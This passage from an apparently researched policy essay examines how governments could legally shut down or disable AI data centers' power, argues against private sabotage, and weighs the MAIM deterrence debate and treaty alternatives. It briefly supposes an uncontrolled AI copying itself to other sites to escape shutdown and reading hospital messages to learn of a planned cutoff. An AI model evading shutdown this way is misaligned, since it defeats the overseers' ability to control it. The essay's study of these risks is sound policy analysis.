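According to Colgan and colleagues, a court order is the most realistic route to a shutdown in the United States if companies don't act voluntarily. Judges can issue temporary orders quickly, sometimes without hearing the other side first, and police already seize computers under warrants. But officials would first have to find the right building, gather evidence and persuade a judge that an unfamiliar danger was real. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) warns that this could take long enough for the AI system to copy itself to another site.

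Suppose an uncontrolled system has a 5% chance of copying itself elsewhere in any given hour. The chance that it is still confined to one site is about 90% after two hours and 54% after 12. If officials cut the wait from 12 hours to two by preparing the legal papers in advance, they would do more to contain the system than they could by damaging equipment after 12 hours.

### How Britain differs

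Britain's electricity law has a similar gap, but its general emergency law is much broader. The Electricity Act 1989 lets ministers direct electricity companies during a civil emergency, which it defines as one likely to disrupt electricity supplies. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including through loss of life or disruption to health services, communications or the supply of money. The 2004 act doesn't mention AI, but an AI system that was disabling hospitals would probably qualify.

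The British government could then make emergency regulations that have the force of law. These can order people to act, and can permit the destruction of property with or without compensation. The government can make them only if existing law would be inadequate or too slow, and the measures must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does, although ministers can make new ones.

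A British minister therefore has a clearer legal route than an American one, but must answer to Parliament within a week. No government has used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the act doesn't provide a tested procedure for shutting down a data center. Officials would still have to find the system and deal with backup power.

### When physical disabling would remain

An operator's refusal to shut down a data center isn't enough to justify damaging its power supply, because the utility can normally disconnect a customer from its own side and police can enter the building with a warrant. When Amazon's site in the United Arab Emirates was on fire, firefighters had both main and backup power shut off without breaking the supply equipment.

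Physical disabling becomes relevant only if the operator and the utility both refuse to shut off the power, delay doing so, or lose control of their equipment. Even then, officials who could reach the supply equipment to damage it could usually bring someone who knew how to switch it off. Damage would be the better choice only if safe disconnection took much longer and the system was doing serious harm in the meantime.

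A government that has no legal authority to order a data center disconnected doesn't gain that authority by damaging its power equipment instead. If a court is holding up the order because the evidence hasn't convinced it, damaging the equipment would evade the court's check on the government.

An American president couldn't assume that an emergency alone gave him the authority to disable a data center's power supply. In June 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Some of the justices left room for action in a more sudden crisis, so a president might still win a case about an AI system that was killing people. An act of Congress that named the responsible official would be a much safer legal basis, as would an existing state disaster law.

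### Property destroyed in an emergency

Six months after the steel case, the Supreme Court considered what the government owes when it destroys private property in an emergency. In December 1941, as Japanese forces advanced on Manila, the US Army took over several companies' oil terminals and prepared to demolish them. It blew them up on December 31, while Japanese troops were entering the city. After the war, the government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals.

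In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), a Supreme Court majority held that the companies had no constitutional right to compensation because the Army had destroyed their terminals to keep them from the enemy, not taken them for its own use. The majority also relied on the common-law principle that in a great fire, the authorities may destroy a few people's property to save many lives. It cited a 1909 case that denied compensation to the owners of a factory in Cuba, which American soldiers had destroyed because they thought it harbored a contagious disease.

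The fire cases resemble an AI emergency more closely than the oil terminals do, because a substation that feeds a dangerous data center isn't dangerous itself, like a sound house in a fire's path. *Caltex* is also a limited precedent. The companies conceded that the Army had the right to destroy the terminals, so the case was only about money. It arose in a war zone, and the majority stressed that each case depends on its own facts. The opinion also quotes an 1871 decision that required the government to prove that the emergency existed before it could justify taking property.

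Two justices dissented in *Caltex*. They accepted that the Army could choose which property to destroy, but argued that the public should bear the cost when the government sacrifices one person's property for the common good. In 2023 a federal appeals court denied constitutional compensation to a Texas woman whose house police had wrecked while trying to capture an armed fugitive. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in 2024, but two justices wrote that whether the Constitution requires compensation in such cases is an important and unresolved question.

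Legislators could promise compensation even if the Constitution doesn't require it. A footnote in *Caltex* repeats the story that in 1666 the Lord Mayor of London refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down to stop a fire because he feared liability for trespass, and half the city burned. A utility manager given an unusual order to cut off a billion-dollar customer might hesitate for the same reason. A law that protected people who obeyed such an order in good faith, and compensated customers who lost power through no fault of their own, could save hours.

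### What a sound authorization would require

Officials should have evidence that the system is running at the site, that it is causing or about to cause grave harm, and that cutting the power would stop it. They should also explain why a less harmful step has failed or would take too long. They should account for backup power, because if it keeps the chips running, a blackout would harm the public without stopping the system.

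One named official, with a deputy, should have the power to decide, and should sign a written order giving reasons. The official shouldn't depend on the AI company, or on its competitors, for all of the technical advice. A court could review the decision beforehand or, if there wasn't time, within a day or two afterward. The order should expire automatically, as British emergency regulations do.

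The utility should know in advance which hospitals, waterworks and people with medical equipment at home share the data center's power supply. Even half an hour's warning would help a hospital check its generators. The warning could also reach the AI system if it was reading the hospital's messages, so officials would need another way to contact the hospital. If a warning was impossible, ambulances and portable generators should be ready before the power went off.

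Before a government damages anything, it should have a plan to restore supply, with repair crews, spare equipment and temporary power for other customers already in place. The plan should also specify who will secure the stored weights before electricity returns.

A government that prepared all this would make physical disabling less likely, because most of the same work would also speed up an ordinary disconnection. Unlike the destruction of a working substation, a disconnection can also be rehearsed, so the government could check whether the generators switch off.

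### Why private sabotage is a different act

Someone who believes that AI threatens humanity might ask why officials are allowed to damage a power supply in an emergency when a private person isn't. Officials can be wrong too, but they have to act under a law, give reasons and answer to a court. They can also warn hospitals and send repair crews. A saboteur acts alone or in secret, usually doesn't know what is running at the site, and can't give a detailed warning without risking arrest.

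Private judgment is also dangerous when many people exercise it separately. Suppose 100 people each consider attacking a data center's power supply, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to attack. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one person can act for everyone, the person most convinced that action is needed makes the decision, and that person is often mistaken.

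Under US federal law, anyone who deliberately does more than $100,000 of damage to an energy facility, or significantly interrupts its operation, faces up to 20 years in prison, and the sentence can be life if someone dies. Planning an attack with others can be enough for a conviction. In August 2025, a judge gave a neo-Nazi leader the full 20 years for conspiring to attack substations around Baltimore, although investigators had stopped the plot.

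A defendant could claim necessity, but American courts generally require an imminent danger, no reasonable legal alternative, and good reason to expect that the act would prevent the harm. An attack on a data center's power supply would probably fail on all three. The defendant could have gone to the police, regulators, courts or the press. The site might have backup power, and the AI developer might have copies of the model elsewhere. The attack would be most likely to hurt neighbors, like the woman who died in Moore County.

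American officials have taken threats to data centers more seriously in 2026. The FBI has increased its contact with data center owners about physical and digital threats, according to cybersecurity professionals cited in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). At a House subcommittee hearing in April, experts urged the federal government to do more to prevent attacks. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, testified that the security of data centers deserves as much attention as the debate over building them. The federal cybersecurity agency had planned to study how a data center failure could spread to services such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown halted the work.

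Some of the violence has targeted people. Bloomberg Government reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data center, and connects the shooting to wider tension over AI construction. Much of that tension is about things like electricity bills, water and land, so it would be wrong to attribute the shooting to worries about AI safety. The letters about fossil fuels after the German attacks suggest that attackers have other political motives too.

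Groups that want to halt advanced AI have publicly rejected violence. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, requires its protests to be peaceful. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the entrances of AI companies, describes itself as nonviolent. Yudkowsky has said that the airstrikes in his 2023 article were a way for governments to enforce a treaty, and that he wasn't calling for violence by individuals.

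These groups also have a strategic reason to oppose sabotage, since they need voters and governments to support limits on AI. An attack that left a town without heating would make it easier to dismiss their arguments as extremism. It would also give AI companies a good reason to reveal less about their sites, and governments can't enforce a limit on AI without knowing where the chips are and what they are being used for.

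## Is the threat credible, and would it make the world safer?

A threat to disable the power supply of a rival's AI data centers would probably not stop a government determined to build superintelligence. A single attack would probably delay the rival by days or weeks, and the attacker would risk a war. The threat might still make the rival more cautious or more willing to negotiate, which is much of what MAIM's supporters hope for. Critics think the threat would also make both sides more likely to attack by mistake.

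### What a deterrent threat needs

Deterrence means discouraging an action by threatening a cost to whoever takes it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique that draws on research into military deterrence, lists seven conditions for success. In short, the threatening state must be able to see what its rival is doing, both sides must understand which step would trigger an attack, the attack must work, and the threatening state must be willing to carry it out. The rival must also care about costs and benefits, and the threatened cost must outweigh what it hopes to gain.

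Deterrence can work by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, or by punishment, which makes the project not worth it even if it succeeds. MAIM relies mostly on denial. Damaging a substation that feeds only an AI site would also be denial, but if the substation also serves a city, residents would experience the attack as punishment, whatever the attacker intended. MIRI notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment, but it may not deter anyone unless failure is almost guaranteed.

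### Can a state see what its rival is doing?

A large AI project is fairly easy to find because it uses so much electricity. A site that draws a gigawatt from the grid needs large power lines and substations, and researchers already follow the construction of such sites in satellite images. A site's electricity use shows roughly how much computing it can do, but not whether the chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

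In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that states might focus on chips and data centers and overlook better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost far less to develop than leading American ones. Its developers credited better algorithms, among other things.

Arnold worries about two kinds of mistake. A state could attack a rival that is stockpiling chips for a national cloud service because it mistakes this for a race to superintelligence, or it could miss a real breakthrough and do nothing. Leaders who think a miss would be far worse will accept many false alarms. If they consider missing a real superintelligence project 20 times as bad as attacking a harmless one, and expect an attack to succeed, they should attack whenever they put the chance that the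 project is real above about 5% (1/21). A rival that understands this low threshold has a reason to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence, not MAIM, and want inspections to reduce the problem. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would need a working threat to get the inspections. The state could try to get them by threatening something unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail, which governments have good reasons to resist.

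Spying could solve this circular problem, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI. But until inspections began, a state would have to decide on incomplete evidence whether to attack.

### Do both sides know where the line is?

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, when AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI objects that there may be no clear moment when this begins. Each model helps researchers a little more than the last, so a developer could use what strategists call salami slicing, approaching the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The speedup METR found at Anthropic fits this gradual pattern, since people were still involved in the research.

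Developers also can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less. After training, developers can still improve the model considerably.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the line doesn't have to be exact. They point out that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, even though nobody has defined precisely which attack would bring a severe American response. This is weak evidence for MAIM, because a blackout is a single event that everyone notices, unlike gradual progress in AI, and America's rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

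The two sides also disagree about how fast a recursion would go. MIRI considers it plausible that it would be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to, while Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years in most projections.

MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or at the concentration of chips in large data centers, because other countries could monitor these more easily. A limit on the electrical capacity of AI sites would be a similar line. It would need regular revision, since newer chips do more work with the same electricity. It would also hold back some useful AI, a drawback MIRI acknowledges in its own proposal.

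### Would the attack stop the project?

Shortly after the MAIM paper appeared, the research organization RAND published *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary that questioned whether the threat of sabotage could deter states. It argued that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

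Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a rival that continues its AI project. The rival would have to spend time and money protecting it, and if the rival refused to negotiate, other states would learn something about its intentions. A threat tied to the most dangerous methods might also push the rival toward safer ones.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker that only wanted to interrupt training would need to hit far fewer targets, but finished models could continue AI research elsewhere.

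MIRI's critique also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides usually continued at a slower pace. David Abecassis, who wrote the critique, had not yet seen an exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. The results of such games depend heavily on their designers' assumptions, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that even destroying much of a country's compute would only delay its AI development.

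A power outage would keep a rival from winning only if the delay were longer than the rival's lead. If a project were six months ahead and an attack stopped it for a month, it would still be five months ahead, so the threat of such an outage gives its government little reason to give up. If the lead were two weeks, the same outage would put the project behind.

The threat is therefore strongest in a close race, but the attacker may need it least then, because a rival that is barely ahead can't dominate anyone. In the comments on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critical article by Wildeford and Delaney, a defender of MAIM argues that two countries would have little reason for sabotage if the gap between them were sure to stay small. But recursive AI self-improvement, the commenter adds, could turn a lead of a few weeks into a very large difference in ability. An attacker might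 gain the most from disabling the power supply just before that happened, if it could recognize the moment.

### Would a state carry it out?

A government might be more willing to disable a data center's power supply than to bomb the data center, because the chips would survive and the people inside would probably be safe. The rival would therefore be more likely to believe this threat than a threat of bombing, but would also fear it less.

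The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review warned of a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks. Chinese leaders would have to consider American superintelligence more dangerous than the war they might start by trying to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney add that training AI is a normal business today, while firing missiles at data centers is far outside accepted behavior.

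Hendrycks and Khoja expect such norms to change once governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They reject RAND's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the pursuit of total dominance deserves that description and that sabotage is self-defense. International law doesn't support this argument, but the argument might still persuade a frightened government.

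In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that milder options such as cyberattacks and covert sabotage may stop working, particularly if AI projects can use AI to fix weaknesses in their own software. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable. A state might fire at a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced system there. Targeting the power supply wouldn't solve this problem, because the attacker would still be using force on a rival's territory, possibly based on the same mistake.

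Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence altogether. An unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say which danger is greater.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has put numbers on the argument for MAIM. He assumes that the United States leads in AI and that China might sabotage it, and divides the argument into three claims:

- China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (about 70% likely).
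- If so, China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both of these happened, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney doesn't calculate the probabilities of the other outcomes, but the same figures imply them.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
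|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it, but causes no six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States refuses to back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | About 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | About 25% |

By these figures, the United States would refuse to back down in 40% of successful Chinese campaigns, probably creating a serious risk of war.

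Delaney describes the three claims as "largely independent", but multiplying their probabilities is valid even if they aren't, because he defines each probability as conditional on the claims before it. The result is accurate only if those conditional probabilities are right, and they are hard to estimate because each country's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Delaney himself notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

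Suppose the American government is equally likely to be cautious or defiant, and China can tell which. If it is cautious, China has a 90% chance of attacking, and the United States then has a 90% chance of backing down. If it is defiant, both chances are 30%. Each averages 60%, but the chance of both happening is 45% (the average of 0.9² and 0.3²), not the 36% you would get by multiplying the averages. Because China would mostly attack when it expected to succeed, the overall estimate would then be about 32%.

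Small changes in judgment affect the result at least as much. Raising all three of Delaney's figures by ten percentage points would make it 39%, and lowering them by ten points would make it 15%.

The estimate also does not quite measure deterrence. Taken literally, the second claim is true only if China attacks, so the 25% leaves out cases in which the threat makes the United States hold back before any attack. But it includes every kind of attack, up to nuclear strikes. Disabling power supplies would rarely cause a six-month delay, so the chance that this alone would make the United States back down is presumably well below 25%.

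### How an attack could be misread

Disabling one site's power supply may seem restrained to the attacker but look like an attack on the whole country to the victim, especially if the attacker uses missiles. Delaney points out that the United States might be unable to tell whether a Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead. A conventional strike meant to cause a local blackout could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

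Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if both sides already believe in it. A government that had never accepted the idea, or whose military commanders hadn't heard of it, would see an attack as plain aggression, not as a warning about its AI project.

A government could also mistake an accident or unrelated sabotage for a rival's attack. Grid equipment sometimes fails by itself, and people with unrelated motives damage it, as the Tacoma burglars did. Suppose that in a week of crisis there is a 2% chance that a rival secretly attacks a site's power supply, and a 4% chance that an accident or an unrelated saboteur causes a similar outage. If an outage happens, then without other evidence there is only about a one-in-three chance that the rival caused it. A government that retaliated would probably be punishing a country that had not caused the outage, though it might be ignoring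 a real warning if it did nothing.

The attacker could remove the doubt by claiming responsibility, but it could then no longer deny the attack to avoid retaliation. An uncontrolled AI system could also be a suspect. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as key to shaping the international response.

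### How developers would adapt

A credible threat to data centers' electricity would encourage developers to buy more backup power, build their own power plants, strengthen their sites and spread their work among more of them. Hendrycks and Khoja see the expense as part of the deterrent because it leaves less money for research. Backup power would cost only 1% as much as the chips in the earlier example, but private power plants and additional sites would cost much more and could cause real delays.

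Some of these precautions would also make an AI project harder to monitor. If a developer moved its work from one large campus to many smaller sites, other countries would find it harder to track and have more reason to fear the worst. A self-sufficient site could also be harder for its own government to shut down in an emergency unless the operator cooperated.

MAIM's supporters therefore want countries to limit such protection, while its critics at RAND recommend more of it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr favors dispersing, concealing and defending AI infrastructure, and a formal promise by each country not to attack the other's. He argues that nuclear deterrence was stable during the Cold War because neither superpower could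 disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on keeping first strikes possible. He and his RAND colleagues warn that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

This disagreement depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge gradually and unevenly, without a moment when one country could dominate the rest. In that case, protecting data centers would remove a temptation to attack, with little loss of safety. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a recursion, well-protected data centers could leave other countries unable to stop a project that was about to dominate them or escape control. The acceleration of AI research in late 2026 makes Mazarr's view somewhat harder to defend. But progress can speed up without a sudden jump, and turning new discoveries into weapons or factories could still take years.

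### What Iran's strikes changed

Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the March 2026 attacks were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers, and that experts expect more. DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of AI data centers* (2026) reports that both sides in the war struck commercial data centers. These strikes make the argument that such attacks are unthinkable much weaker, at least in wartime.

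Kutuzov, writing for the website Oninvest, connects Iran's strikes to MAIM, but Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), interprets such attacks as a message that direct conflict with Iran brings serious losses, which is deterrence by punishment rather than by denial.

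Iran also seems to have attacked without knowing much about its targets. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites were doing military work for the United States or Israel. Iranian state media even claimed that the purpose of the attacks was to find out. Deterrence theorists say a stable threat requires good information, but a state can attack without it.

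The strikes don't appear to have deterred the Gulf countries from building AI data centers. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) reports that their governments intended to continue. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology, and the investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar. Soliman argues that threats often lead governments to invest more in a strategic industry, as Taiwan did with computer chips.

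His evidence comes partly from conversations with Gulf officials, who had an incentive to sound confident. He was also writing four months before Amazon announced that some of its losses were permanent, and most of the American companies involved were saying little about their plans. Still, if direct hits on data centers didn't change these governments' minds, the threat of a power cut probably wouldn't either.

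Soliman recommends that the Gulf countries spread out their sites, build redundant power and cooling, and strengthen their air defenses, which would weaken a later threat to the power supply. According to figures he cites, about 5% of the ballistic missiles and drones that Iran launched through May 6 got through (403 of 7,409). Good air defenses make a limited attack less likely to succeed, and a larger one would look more like the start of a general war.

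### Would the world be safer with the threat?

Even if the threat worked, it might not be worth the risk. Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to a joint slowdown, MAIM leads to nuclear war, or the United States races ahead unopposed. Which is preferable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

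His probabilities allow a rough comparison. Suppose a slowdown would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 20 percentage points. His 25% chance of a slowdown would then reduce the overall risk by about five points. If the 17% of cases in which the United States refused to back down led to nuclear war 10% of the time, they would add a little under two points of risk, and MAIM would look worthwhile. If they led to nuclear war more than 30% of the time, MAIM would do more harm than good.

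This calculation treats both catastrophes as equally bad and ignores any wars that would happen without MAIM. Nobody has good evidence for either the 20 points or the 30%, so reasonable people could use the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions.

### Less dangerous ways to the same end

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House expected to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

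On November 20, the US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement doesn't limit the development of superintelligence, but after an unexplained blackout, a government could use the incident channel to ask its rival for an explanation before deciding whether to retaliate. The rival might lie, but the government would lose very little by asking.

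A verified agreement would go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes halting dangerous AI advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Such an agreement could meet the conditions that are hardest to meet under MAIM, because both countries would know what was prohibited and inspectors could look for violations. It would also limit both countries. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI, and that this would make the United States more willing to slow down.

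A treaty would still be difficult to enforce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but find few concrete proposals strong enough to restrain a major power. States might therefore keep the threat of sabotage in reserve even under a treaty. The threat would be less dangerous then, because a state would have evidence from inspections and could try sanctions before using force.

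A joint off-switch could work through the site's operator, who would stop a specified project while inspectors checked that its chips were idle. Electricity meters could help because idle chips use much less power than busy ones, but they can't distinguish permitted computing from forbidden computing. If the suspicion was wrong, the operator could restart the project after losing a few days of work, whereas a mistaken attack on the power supply might already have led to war between the two governments.
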